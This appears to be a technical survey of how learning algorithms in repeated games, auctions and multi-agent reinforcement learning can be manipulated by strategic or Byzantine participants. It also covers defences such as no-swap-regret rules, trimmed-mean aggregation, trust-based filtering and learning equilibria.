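A learner can be protected from manipulation without seeing what its opponent does. Blum and Mansour also give a no-swap-regret rule for a learner that observes only its own payoffs, so a completely uncoupled rule can be non-manipulable. This does not contradict Shah and Marden's impossibility theorems, because a no-swap-regret rule is not guaranteed to maximise welfare.

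### Non-manipulable does not mean unharmed

Capping the opponent's payoff at $V$ does little for the learner if the learner does badly when the opponent gets $V$. Suppose two participants can each yield or stand firm. If both yield, each earns 3. If only one stands firm, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both stand firm, both earn 0. An opponent who stands firm in every round gets its Stackelberg payoff of 4. The learner yields and earns 1, the lowest payoff to which any opponent could hold it. Its swap regret is zero because yielding is its best response in every round. In the proportional auction, too, a bidder who commits to a high bid can gain at the expense of a no-swap-regret rival.

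Swap regret therefore measures how well the learner responded to what the opponent did, but doesn't account for whether the learner could have induced the opponent to act differently. A learner that refused to yield might teach some opponents to back down, though it would earn 0 while it tried.

One reason to prefer no-swap-regret rules is a 2024 result by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, cited by Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*. It shows that these rules are Pareto-optimal, while mean-based no-regret rules are Pareto-dominated. Roughly, a learner using a mean-based rule could switch to another rule that does at least as well whatever the opponent wants and better in some cases, but a learner using a no-swap-regret rule has no such alternative.

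Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, defend non-manipulability on the different grounds that it makes the opponent simple to deal with. Sellers on an online marketplace may not know exactly what its owner is trying to maximise, and it would help them if the owner had no reason to do anything more complicated than choose one strategy and keep to it. This is a reasonable goal, but a weaker one than protection from loss.

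### Several learners against one opponent

With more than one learner, even the opponent's basic guarantee fails. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which one learner chooses T or B, another chooses L or R, and a third player has only one action. The two learners always receive the same payoff.

| Learners' actions | Payoff to each learner | Payoff to the third player |
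|---|---|---|
| T, L | 1 | 0 |
| B, R | 1 | 1 |
| T, R | 0 | 0 |
| B, L | 0 | −1 |

The learners do best when they coordinate, and they do equally well at (T, L) and (B, R). If they start at (T, L) and stay there, they have no regret of either kind. The third player then gets 0 in every round, although its Stackelberg payoff is 1 under the usual assumption that the learners choose the equilibrium that is best for it.

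The guarantee still fails without that assumption. D'Andrea changes the third player's payoffs to 0 at (T, L) and (B, R), 1 at (T, R) and −1 at (B, L). Every equilibrium between the learners then gives the third player 0. But the learners can also cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L) without swap regret, which gives the third player an average of −1/3.

The learners can do this because their actions are correlated over time. When all the learners have no swap regret and their opponent keeps to one strategy, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which no learner gains by replacing one of its actions with another. There are usually more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria. D'Andrea proves that the opponent can still secure the payoff from its best fixed strategy when the learners respond with whichever correlated equilibrium is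 worst for it.

These examples limit what a deviator can count on. They don't show that several learners are easier to exploit. The third player has only one action, so it cannot exploit anyone.

### Why separate protection is not joint protection

Collina and colleagues call a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if no opponent, whatever its payoffs, can earn more in the long run by adapting than by committing to its best fixed strategy. They show that a group can be manipulable even if every member runs a no-swap-regret rule.

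In one example, the opponent picks 0 or 1 in each round and two learners each try to match it. The opponent earns 1 if the learners' choices differ and 0 otherwise. Both learners run the same version of Blum and Mansour's rule and see the same history, so in each round they play 1 with the same probability $p$, though they draw their actions independently. The opponent's expected payoff is the probability that their choices differ, $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$.

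The opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, which keeps its past choices balanced and $p$ very close to 1/2, so it earns almost 1/2 a round. No fixed strategy does as well. Even a fair coin produces more of one choice than the other by chance, which tilts both learners in the same direction and makes them agree more often.

The argument that works for a single learner fails for two because swap regret groups the rounds by one learner's action at a time. Each learner may respond well to the average of what happened when it played 0, but the two may still not respond well jointly to what happened when one played 0 and the other played 1.

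The effect in this example is small. The proof guarantees the alternating opponent an advantage of about 0.00001 a round, although a rough original estimate puts its advantage over a fair coin nearer 0.015. The learners also lose practically nothing, since they match the opponent about half the time in either case. The example refutes a general claim about manipulation, but it is not evidence that learners with separate no-swap-regret rules typically suffer from it.

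### A joint protocol built from equilibrium responses

If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single learner and the two-player theory would apply. Collina and colleagues assume they can't, because competitors may not trust one another and regulators often restrict what they may share. Their protocol instead steers average play towards a set of acceptable outcomes:

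$$S = \text{conv}\{\, y \otimes q : q \text{ is a Nash equilibrium among the learners when the opponent plays } y \,\}.$$

Here $y \otimes q$ is the distribution of joint actions when the opponent plays the fixed mixture $y$ and the learners independently play $q$. "Conv" adds all averages of such outcomes. No learner has swap regret anywhere in $S$. The opponent's payoff from an average of outcomes is the average of its payoffs from those outcomes, so it can't do better in $S$ than at the best single outcome $y \otimes q$.

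To reach $S$, the learners keep a running total $U$ of the differences between actual play and a sequence of target points in $S$. Each round works as follows.

1. Every learner computes a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game. The learners have their real payoffs, and an imaginary opponent earns more the further it pushes play in the direction of $U$.
2. The learners play their parts of this equilibrium. The whole equilibrium, including the imaginary opponent's part, is the round's target $s$, which lies in $S$.
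3. The real opponent acts, producing the outcome $k$. The imaginary opponent was already pushing as hard as it could, so the real one cannot push harder: $\langle U, k - s\rangle \le 0$.
4. The learners add $k - s$ to $U$.

The inequality in step 3 means the squared length of $U$ grows by at most 2 a round, so after $T$ rounds average play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of $S$. After 20,000 rounds, it is within 0.01. If the learners all break ties in the same way, they don't need to exchange messages during play, because each can compute the same $U$ from the opponent's past actions.

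Reaching $S$ can still leave an opponent with a reason to adapt. With a fixed strategy, it might face an equilibrium among the learners that it dislikes, and it might get a better one by varying its play. Collina and colleagues therefore add an opening phase of about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, in which the opponent can signal the equilibrium it wants by how often it plays one particular action. The learners then play that equilibrium as long as the opponent's behaviour stays consistent with its request.

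This makes the objection about harm stronger than it was for one learner. The protocol removes the advantage of adapting, partly by raising what the opponent gets from a fixed strategy. If one equilibrium is good for the learners and another is bad for them, an opponent that prefers the bad one can ask for it and get it. A seller who wanted protection from the marketplace's owner might reasonably refuse to join.

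The protocol also requires every learner to know every other learner's payoff function, though not the opponent's, so the rule is far from uncoupled. The guarantee takes these payoffs as given and does not cover a learner that lied about its own payoffs beforehand.

### The cost of computing it

The protocol requires a new Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that no other protocol can avoid this difficulty in general. In their proof, two learners play an arbitrary two-player game, and an added opponent sees their probabilities each round and can name one learner and one alternative action. The opponent earns whatever that learner would have gained by switching to that action, so its average payoff measures how far the learners are from a Nash equilibrium.

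When the learners are in equilibrium, the opponent can earn nothing. Jointly non-manipulable learners with no regret would have to keep the opponent's long-run average payoff close to 0, which would require them to be near equilibrium in most rounds. One could then find an approximate equilibrium of the original game by running the learners and picking a round at random. If the learners were fast, this would be a fast general method for finding approximate equilibria, and most complexity theorists believe no such method exists.

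The theorem concerns rules that work in every finite game. It leaves room for fast rules in games with helpful structure, such as auctions.

### When another learner defects

Joint non-manipulability holds only while every learner follows the protocol. If one defects, the others can lose that guarantee, but each can still protect itself. Collina and colleagues add a test that each learner runs privately.

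The learner works out from the public history what all the others should be doing, and from that how much it should expect to gain on average from each possible swap of its own actions. It then estimates the actual gains from its realised payoffs. To learn about actions it would otherwise avoid, it plays a random action with probability $T^{-1/4}$ in each round. If the estimated and expected gains differ by too much, it permanently abandons the protocol and switches to the version of Blum and Mansour's rule that needs only its own payoffs.

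A compliant learner therefore has vanishing average swap regret whatever the other learners do. If everyone complies, the chance of any false alarm shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the test preserves the joint guarantee. The learner does not identify who defected, and it may miss some defections, but only ones that leave its own swap regret small.

The guarantee is informative only after a very large number of rounds. For two learners with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, swap regret can't exceed 2 a round. The paper's explicit bound is still about 2 a round after a million rounds and falls to about 0.5 after a billion (original arithmetic). Actual regret could be far lower than the bound, but Collina and colleagues report no simulations that would show it.

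### Bidders facing a strategic seller

This approach has produced its most usable rules in auctions. First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, now dominate online advertising, and learning algorithms bid in millions of them. The deviator here is the seller, who may change the reserve price (the lowest bid it will accept) or even the auction's format from round to round.

Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg showed in 2018, as Zhao recounts, that a seller free to choose any auction format can extract the entire value of a bidder who uses a mean-based rule. They also showed that a seller who only adjusts reserve prices in first-price auctions can earn more from such a bidder than from Myerson's optimal auction, the best one-off auction for a seller who knows how bidders' values are distributed. For one bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,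 Myerson's auction is a fixed price of 1/2, which brings in 1/4 a round on average, while full extraction would bring in 1/2.

A bidding rule is strategically robust if it keeps the seller's long-run average revenue from exceeding Myerson's level. Cai and colleagues point out that a bidder could achieve this by always bidding 0, but would then give up almost all chance of a profit. The aim is to combine robustness with low regret.

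Two papers from 2026 show that almost any standard learning method can do this if the bidder applies it to the right quantities. Both build on Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), who proved it for one method, gradient ascent. The bidder describes its strategy by the probability of each possible bid, and assigns higher bids to higher values. After each round, it computes the slope of its expected payoff with respect to each of these probabilities, and gives the slopes to the learning method as if they were the payoffs of separate actions.

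The regret that the method minimises is then linearised regret, which replaces the payoff curve in each round with a straight line touching it at the current strategy. The curve bends downwards, so the line never understates the gain from switching, and low linearised regret implies low ordinary regret. It also limits the seller. Zhao shows that, in each round, the seller's expected revenue exceeds that of a certain truthful auction (one in which bidders do best by bidding their values) by exactly the bidders' combined linearised gain from switching to a bid of 0. No truthful auction can beat Myerson's, so over $T$ rounds

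$$\text{seller's revenue} \;\le\; T \cdot \text{Myerson's revenue} + \text{bidders' total linearised regret}.$$

Ordinary regret can't replace linearised regret here. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the buyer's regret is negative, meaning the buyer outperforms every fixed strategy, but the seller still earns more than Myerson's revenue by a constant amount per round.

The two papers make different assumptions. Zhao allows many bidders, all using the method, and lets the seller choose a new format every round after seeing their strategies but before their values are drawn. In every format, raising a bid must never reduce the chance of winning, and a bid of 0 must cost nothing. The theorem doesn't cover a seller who could charge an entry fee, because the argument compares the bidder with one who always bids 0. Each bidder must also know the distribution of its own values and be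 able to work out what each alternative bid would have won and cost.

Cai and colleagues consider a single buyer in first-price auctions and drop the requirement that it know its value distribution. The buyer estimates the distribution from the values it has seen, then shifts a little probability towards 0. Without the shift, it might overestimate its own values and let the seller earn more than the true Myerson revenue.

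Their method also has lower regret when bids are fine-grained. With $K$ possible positive bids, total regret is of order $\sqrt{TK}$ for gradient ascent and $\sqrt{T\log K}$ for multiplicative weights used in the new way. For a thousand bids and a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret per round is roughly 0.03 for gradient ascent and 0.003 for multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights is one of the rules that Braverman and colleagues had shown how to exploit, so in auctions what a bidder learns from can matter more than which learning method it uses.

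Robust bidders can still earn little when the seller is a monopolist. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a seller who always posts a price of 1/2 leaves the buyer with an average profit of 1/8, and strategic robustness does not increase that profit.

Sellers can still earn revenue from bidders who use safer rules. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies bidders with fixed values and a seller who does not strategise. If all the bidders have no swap regret, average revenue is eventually at least roughly the second-highest value. The proven bound on the time this takes grows with the fifth power of the number of bid levels, but bids settled faster than that in the experiments.

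All these auction results depend on the seller wanting revenue. Collina and colleagues note that earlier work on several learners relied on knowing the opponent's aim and on the structure of a single-item auction. A marketplace owner who wanted a particular bidder to win would pose a different problem, as would a rival bidder, who gains by winning more often rather than by making others pay more, or a user who misreports values to their own bidding agent.

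## The case for tolerating and filtering out bad participants

A bidder with a no-swap-regret rule learns from what its rivals do. In many decentralised systems, participants also learn from what others tell them, so a deviator can influence them through its messages as well as its actions. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems plan for Byzantine participants, who may do anything, and look for an update rule that still leads the rest to an acceptable result.

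### How one participant takes over a shared estimate

The failure this approach addresses is easy to produce in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied a team whose members want to maximise the team's average reward but keep their own rewards private. No member can compute the average directly, so they estimate it together using a rule that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018.

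1. Every member observes the state of the environment and everyone's actions, and receives its own reward.
2. It moves its estimate of the team's average reward a small step towards the reward it has just received. It also updates its estimate of how much future reward each state leads to.
3. It adjusts its policy to favour actions that these estimates rate as good for the team.
4. It sends its estimates to its neighbours, then replaces them with a weighted average of its own and theirs.

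When everyone complies, averaging combines the effects of each member's reward on the shared estimate. The deviator follows every step except that, in the last one, it sends its estimates but ignores the ones it receives.

Suppose five members each estimate a single number and give all five estimates equal weight. The deviator's reward is always 10 and the others' rewards are always 0, so the true average is 2. The deviator's estimate stays at 10. In every round, averaging moves the others' estimates a fifth of the way towards 10, while their own rewards pull them back towards 0 in proportion to the step size. Their estimates settle at 8.3 with a step size of 0.05, and at 9.8 with a step size of 0.005 (original arithmetic). The convergence proof for the rule needs step sizes that shrink towards zero, so the others' own rewards eventually have no effect on their estimates.

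Figura and colleagues prove the general version for estimates that are linear in known features of the state. Everyone's estimates converge to the ones that fit the deviator's reward, and everyone's policy then converges to one that locally maximises the deviator's objective, up to the error in the estimates. The deviator can cause this while sending only accurate estimates of its own reward. A participant that could send messages but not receive them because of a fault would have the same effect.

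In the experiment, five members moved around a 6-by-6 grid. Each lost reward for every cell between it and its own target, and for every collision. They trained for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, using neural networks instead of the linear estimates in the proof. All five reached their targets when everyone complied, but when member 1 ignored the others' estimates, only member 1 reached its target. The paper presents the rewards only as graphs, so the size of the loss is hard to state.

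The deviator gained little in this experiment because it also learned a near-optimal policy when everyone complied. The other agents affect its reward only through collisions, so a team that maximises that reward gains nothing by sending them to their own targets. The deviator could gain far more from the same attack in a task where it needed the others' help.

### Discarding extreme reports

The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a summary that a few bad reports cannot move far. Suppose a participant receives five reports of a rival's bid. Four are honest but slightly inaccurate, at 0.42, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.47, with an average of 0.445. The fifth comes from a deviator. The participant can average all five reports, or it can use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three.

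| Deviator's report | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.437 |
| 0.46 | 0.448 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 1.356 | 0.453 |
| 500 | 100.356 | 0.453 |

The deviator can move the plain average by any amount, but it can move the trimmed mean only between 0.437 and 0.453. Reporting an extreme false value moves the trimmed mean no further than reporting a moderate one.

A participant can limit the effect of bad reports without identifying who sent them. Suppose at most $D$ reports are bad, and the participant drops the $D$ highest and the $D$ lowest. If a bad report survives, at most $D-1$ of the dropped reports at either end can be bad, so each end includes at least one honest report. The surviving bad report therefore lies between two honest ones and has the same effect as some weighted average of them. The participant needs at least $2D+1$ reports so that at least one remains after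 trimming.

The trimmed mean limits a deviator's influence more tightly when the honest reports are closer together. If the four honest reports were 0, 0, 10 and 10, the deviator could put the trimmed mean anywhere from 3.3 to 6.7. Honest reports of a single rival's bid should nearly agree, but estimates that each member has adjusted towards a different private reward will not, at least while the members are still learning.

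### Trimming when the estimate has several parts

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that trimming can also fail because an estimate usually consists of many numbers. In its example, the environment is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. Three honest members receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and each receives 4 less in state 1. Two parameters describe the team's average reward. The first is its level in state 0, which should be 2, and the second is its change from state 0 to state 1, which should be −4. A deviator always sends 5 for the first and −10 for the second.

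The honest members trim each parameter separately. The deviator's level of 5 is always the highest, so they drop it along with the lowest honest level. Its change of −10 is always the lowest, so they drop it along with the highest honest change. They never use the deviator's numbers, but the values they keep combine high levels with steep falls, a combination that no honest member's rewards support.

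The paper's remedy relies on all members describing states by the same features. An honest update moves the parameters in a direction that all members know, by a distance that depends only on the gap between the reward the member received and the one it predicted. A receiver can therefore work backwards from a neighbour's new parameters to the gap that would have produced them, and this calculation is exact once the members' previous estimates agree. The receiver discards the most extreme gaps, averages the rest, and uses the result to update its own parameters. It also reduces a deviator's parameters, however many there are, to a single gap that is subject to the same trimming.

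The table compares the two methods when members drop the highest and lowest of the four values each time. The last two rows are original calculations for small step sizes.

| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest members' rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| True average | 2 | −2 |
| Estimate when trimming each parameter | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Estimate when trimming the gaps | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Trimming the parameters gives an estimate for state 0 higher than any honest member's reward, which matches the simulation results of Figura and colleagues. Trimming the gaps keeps both estimates within the range of honest rewards, though each is still off by 0.5.

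The guarantee for the new method requires that each honest member have at most $H$ bad neighbours and that the network be $(2H+1)$-robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. This robustness stops the honest members from splitting into camps that each discard the other's reports as extreme. If every member can communicate with every other, the network needs at least $4H+1$ members to meet the condition, which means five to tolerate one bad member and nine to tolerate two.

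Under these conditions, the honest members' estimates converge to a common, bounded value, whatever the bad members send. If the bad members' own policies eventually settle, the honest members' policies end up within a bounded distance of a local optimum for their average reward. These bounds can be large, as the example shows, but some error seems unavoidable in a workable method. According to a 2014 result by Vaidya that the paper cites, eliminating the bad members' influence entirely would require a number of reliable members proportional to the number of bad ones times the number of parameters. A network with thousands of parameters could not meet this requirement.

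The optimum here is also modest, since it is only the best the honest members can do while the bad members keep acting as they do. Figura and colleagues filter the bad members' messages but do not try to undo the effects of those members' actions.

### A false message can be discarded, but an action cannot

In a game, actions matter even more, because each participant's payoff depends directly on what the others do. In the proportional auction, suppose bidder 1 holds its bid at 0.64 instead of the equilibrium bid of 0.444. Bidder 2 sees this bid perfectly, so there is no false message to filter, and it makes its best reply, 0.16. Bidder 1 then earns 0.96 instead of 0.889, and bidder 2 earns 0.04 instead of 0.111 (original arithmetic).

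Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* how bad participants affect games differently from distributed optimisation, in which participants jointly minimise a sum of private costs. In distributed optimisation, each private cost depends only on decisions that its owner controls or has agreed to, so a designer can drop the bad participants' costs from the sum and the remaining problem still makes sense. In a game, the honest participants' costs would still depend on the bad participants' decisions.

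Any method for reaching equilibrium despite bad participants must therefore filter their messages and also make some assumption about how they act.

### Liars who still act as prescribed

In *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, Gadjov and Pavel (2021) assume that bad participants lie about actions but choose their own actions as prescribed. Their example is a group of drones moving into formation. A drone can measure the positions of nearby drones but relies on messages for the positions of distant ones.

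The direct measurements are essential. A participant can notice that some report is false if its actual cost differs from the cost it calculated from the reports, but in general it can't tell which report is responsible. Nor can trimming settle the matter if a drone has two neighbours who disagree about the position of a fourth drone. The method therefore uses two networks: an observation network, which is always accurate but covers only some participants, and a communication network, which covers everybody but may carry lies. Each truthful participant keeps an estimate of everyone's action and repeats these steps:

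1. It exchanges estimates with its neighbours.
2. For each participant it can observe, it uses the true action.
3. For each of the others, it drops up to $D$ reports above its own estimate and up to $D$ below it. It then averages the remaining reports with its own estimate.
4. It calculates the slope of its own cost at these estimates, and moves its action a small step in the direction that lowers the cost.

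Each truthful participant must receive messages from at least $2D+1$ neighbours, of whom at most $D$ may be bad. This is not enough, because if all information about participant 7 reaches one part of the network through participant 4, participant 4 can invent participant 7's action for everyone there.

The second condition rules out such bottlenecks. Whenever a group includes everyone who can observe participant 7 but leaves somebody out, at least one person outside it must receive messages from $2D+1$ of its members. That person drops at most $2D$ reports, so at least one report from the group remains and the person becomes informed too. Repeating the argument with that person added to the group shows that the information reaches the whole network.

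If these conditions hold, and the costs are well-behaved enough that the game has a single equilibrium, everyone's actions and estimates converge exactly to it. This is a stronger result than is usual in distributed optimisation. Resilient methods there usually reach only some mixture of the participants' individual optima, partly because a bad participant can look just like a normal one with a different cost.

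The method achieves this by assuming that every bad participant takes the same small steps down its own true cost as a truthful participant would, using information from truthful participants only. Gadjov and Pavel argue that a self-interested liar also wants to lower its own cost and would protect itself from other liars. But a bidder that wants a higher payoff would rather hold its bid at 0.64 than follow the slope down to 0.444. Their argument fits a short-sighted deviator but not one that plans ahead. It also leaves out a drone that cannot move because its motor has failed, although it covers a drone with a failed radio. They suggest relaxing the assumption in future work.

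The speed guarantee has little practical use either. In the simulation, 96 robots moved into formation with a step size of 1/40. For that many robots, the proof would require a step size below $10^{-60}$, even with the most favourable averaging weights (original arithmetic). The authors acknowledge that their bound is very conservative, because it covers the worst possible pattern of discarded messages. Twelve of the robots were adversarial, but they only added random noise to their estimates, so the simulation was closer to a test of faulty radios than of deliberate deception.

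### Scoring the honest decisions alone

Liu and colleagues do without both the direct observations and the restriction on how bad participants act. They consider competing companies, each with several cooperating subsidiaries. In their market example, each subsidiary decides how much to supply, and prices depend on total supply. Costs and market limits change over time and include random shocks, and a subsidiary learns its own cost function only after deciding.

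An honest subsidiary sees its own costs and the messages it receives. It knows that at most $b$ subsidiaries are bad, but not which ones. It keeps an estimate of everyone's decision, updates the estimates with trimmed means, and uses them instead of the true decisions to calculate its costs. Since random shocks can make an honest report look extreme, the method also reduces the noise in each report so that trimming removes fewer honest ones. Each honest subsidiary needs at least $2b+1$ incoming neighbours, and information must still be able to spread through the network after removing the bad subsidiaries and up to $b$ links into each honest one.

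The guarantee is about what the paper calls resilient regret. This measures how much higher an honest participant's cost would be than at equilibrium if everyone else, including the bad participants, made their equilibrium decisions. Unlike ordinary regret, it does not depend on what the others actually play. Liu and colleagues state that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round goes to zero.

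This measure excludes the bad participants' actions from the score, but those actions still affect what honest participants earn. Suppose bidder 2 in the auction always bids its equilibrium bid of 2/9 while bidder 1 keeps bidding 0.64. Bidder 2's resilient regret is zero, because 2/9 is the best response to a rival who bids at equilibrium. Its actual payoff is about 0.036, a third of the 0.111 it would earn at equilibrium. The guarantee therefore covers whether honest participants are misled into choosing the wrong actions, but it doesn't limit how much they lose.

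The theorem's step sizes raise a further doubt. The step size is the distance a decision moves divided by the slope of the cost, and in round $t$ it must shrink faster than $1/t^3$. The step sizes therefore add up to at most $1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + \dots$, or about 1.2. If a single honest participant acts alone with a cost of $0.05(x-x^*)^2$, the slope is a tenth of its distance from the optimum $x^*$. It would cover at most about an eighth of the initial distance, and its regret would grow in proportion to time (original arithmetic). Unless the stated conditions contain a misprint, the theorem's guarantee appears too strong.

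The simulations are more encouraging. In the larger one, 10 of 100 subsidiaries were bad and sent random noise, very large numbers, reversed signs or scaled copies of honest messages. The authors report that resilient regret grew more slowly than time under all four attacks. By the paper's counts, however, one company had six bad subsidiaries while the trimming allowed for three, so the proof does not cover this test. The simulation also tested only attacks made through messages, which the filter is designed to handle.

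### Excluding bad participants from the game

A bad participant's actions would stop mattering if the others could identify it and exclude it. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for aggregative games, in which each participant's cost depends on its own action and on a total over all participants. The proportional auction has this form, since a bidder needs to know only its own bid and the sum of the bids.

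Each time a participant hears from a neighbour, it receives a trust observation, a number between 0 and 1 based on physical evidence such as the characteristics of a wireless signal. A single observation may be wrong, but on average the number is above 1/2 for a legitimate neighbour and below 1/2 for a malicious one. The participant subtracts 1/2 from each observation, adds up the results, and treats the neighbour as legitimate as long as the total is at least zero.

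Small differences are enough to expose a malicious neighbour if there are many observations. Suppose a malicious neighbour's observations average 0.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it still passes as legitimate is below 14% after 100 observations and below 0.005% after 500 (original arithmetic). To collect observations faster, participants exchange several rounds of messages for every change of action. According to Guo and colleagues, the time needed to classify everyone correctly depends mainly on the pair of neighbours with the weakest evidence, not on the number of participants.

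Participants track the total by adding each new change to a running estimate, so the estimate has to start from the right values. If someone is excluded partway through, those starting values may be wrong for the group that remains. The method corrects this by having participants broadcast whom they trust.

This approach needs no limit on the number of bad participants. Trimming fails once more than $D$ of a participant's neighbours are bad, but this approach only requires that legitimate participants can reach one another without passing through malicious ones. The paper reports a proof that play converges to the equilibrium among the legitimate participants. It also gives convergence rates for the version without malicious participants. With a constant step size, actions approach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium at a geometric rate. With step sizes of $1/(k+1)^r$ in iteration $k$, where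 $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, they converge to the equilibrium itself, and the squared distance to it shrinks in proportion to $1/(k+1)^{2r-1}$.

The filtering depends entirely on the trust observations. Signal characteristics might expose an intruder who impersonates a legitimate participant, but they seem much less likely to expose a legitimate participant that sends false numbers from its own transmitter, since the signal would be genuine. A self-interested deviator like the one Shah and Marden describe would probably go undetected.

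The model also assumes that the total in each participant's cost includes only legitimate participants' actions. This could be realistic in an auction, where the seller can refuse a bid. In a wind farm, the other turbines can ignore a bad turbine's reports, but its wake still slows the wind that reaches them.

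## The case for making the prescribed rule the most profitable one

If a turbine's owner broke the update rule to earn more, a protocol that made compliance more profitable would solve the problem, and no one would need to filter messages or inspect the controller. Such a protocol is incentive compatible, meaning that no participant can profit from breaking it while the others follow it. It would not stop an owner who wants to do damage no matter how much money they lose.

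### Update rules in equilibrium

Participants who meet repeatedly can punish one another without any payments, because each can respond tomorrow to what another does today. As *Robust Learning Equilibrium* recounts, most work on learning in games asks where a set of update rules leads if everyone adopts them. In 2004, Brafman and Tennenholtz instead required the rules themselves to be in equilibrium, whichever game the participants turn out to be playing. A set of rules $f$ is a learning equilibrium if

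$$U_i(\omega; f_i, f_{-i}) \ge U_i(\omega; g_i, f_{-i})$$

for every participant $i$, every other rule $g_i$ and every possible game $\omega$, where $U_i$ is $i$'s average payoff in the long run.

The paper gives an example with two possible games. The column player, but not the row player, knows which one they are playing. After each round, each player sees only its own payoff.

| Actions (row, column) | Payoffs in game A | Payoffs in game B |
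|---|---|---|
| a, a | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| b, b | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| a, b | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| b, a | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |

If either player chooses a third action, n, both get 0, except that in game A the row player gets 1 for playing b against n.

Both players start with a and then alternate between b and a, as long as their own payoffs alternate between 1 and 5. After any other payoff, a player switches to n for good. A player who complies earns 3 a round on average. A player who deviates can get 6 once, but then gets at most 1 a round.

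This rule is completely uncoupled, since it uses only a player's own actions and payoffs. The impossibility theorem for payoff-only learning doesn't apply because the rule has to work in just two games. With so few games, the players could reach maximum welfare by settling on whichever action paid 5 instead of alternating. If they kept the same punishment, neither would have a reason to deviate (original check).

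However, the punishment is permanent, so if both players choose n by mistake in the first round, they earn 0 from then on. In game A, the row player would then earn more by abandoning the rule and playing b. A robust learning equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring that following the rules from then on still be a learning equilibrium, whatever the players do in the first $T$ rounds, for any $T$.

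### Bidding with the right amount of memory

The paper's main construction is a robust learning equilibrium for a repeated first-price auction. In each round, a seller offers one item, and chance breaks any tie for the highest bid. Values and bids are whole numbers. After each round, everyone learns the winning bid and how many buyers made it, but not the losing bids or anyone's value. Each buyer follows a rule called MaxBid:

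1. Bid 1 in the first round.
2. After that, look back over the remembered rounds for the highest winning bid that somebody else made or shared.
3. Bid one more than that, but never more than your own value minus 1.
4. If you won every remembered round alone, lower your bid by 1.

(The printed formula would leave buyers who tie at 1 stuck there. These steps follow the paper's examples, in which they move up.)

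Suppose buyer 1 values the item at 7 and buyer 2 at 5. Both bid 1, 2, 3 and then 4. Buyer 2 stops there, and buyer 1 bids 5, wins, and earns 2 a round. The item goes to the buyer who values it most, so welfare, including the seller's revenue, is as high as possible.

How long the buyers remember determines whether this is an equilibrium. If they remember only the last round, buyer 2 can profit by bidding 1, 1, 3 over and over:

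| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1's bid | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Buyer 2's bid | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Buyer 2 wins every third round at a price of 3 and averages 2/3 a round instead of 0. Buyer 1 also gains, averaging 7/3 instead of 2, while the seller's revenue falls from 5 a round to 10/3 (this report's calculation).

A longer memory limits this profit. Once buyer 2 has won at 3, buyer 1 bids at least 4 for as long as it remembers the loss, so buyer 2 can win at a profit only once at each price. The paper proves that if values go up to $m$, a deviator gains at most about $m^2$ in total over one memory span. With values up to 10 and a memory of 1,000 rounds, that is at most about 0.1 a round. If the memory keeps growing, the average gain goes to zero. The other buyers don't have to identify the deviator, because they punish it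 by bidding as usual.

Misreporting payoffs isn't profitable here either. Buyer 2 could win by acting as if the item were worth 8, but it would then pay 7 for an item it values at 5.

With unlimited memory, though, a single early mistake has permanent effects. Suppose the values are 7 and 3, and buyer 2 accidentally bids 5 in the first round. Buyer 1 then bids 6 forever and earns 1 a round. Since buyer 2 never bids above 2 again, buyer 1 would earn more by breaking the rule. A robust equilibrium therefore needs a memory that keeps growing but eventually drops each past round, such as one that covers the most recent half of the history.

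Forgetting also protects the buyers when monitoring fails. The announcements may be wrong in any pattern, and differently for each buyer, as long as the errors stop after some finite number of rounds, which nobody needs to know.

Persistent errors are different, and the seller has a motive to cause them. In the first example, the seller could falsely announce that two buyers had tied at 5, which would lead buyer 1 to bid 6, and could repeat the announcement whenever buyer 1 was about to forget it. The buyers' equilibrium depends on public monitoring that the seller probably controls. It also protects against only one deviator at a time, so two buyers who agreed to keep their bids at 1 would both gain at the seller's expense.

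### A deviation that looks like a crash

Punishment is harder to use when a deviation can be mistaken for an accident. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) studies $n$ participants who exchange messages to agree on 0 or 1. Each prefers one value but would rather accept the other than have no agreement, and any of them might crash. The protocol must be fair, meaning that each surviving participant's preference has at least a $1/n$ chance of prevailing. Anyone who detects a deviation can punish it by blocking agreement.

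A proof shows that if even one participant might crash, every fair protocol leaves some situation in which a participant has a reason to deviate.

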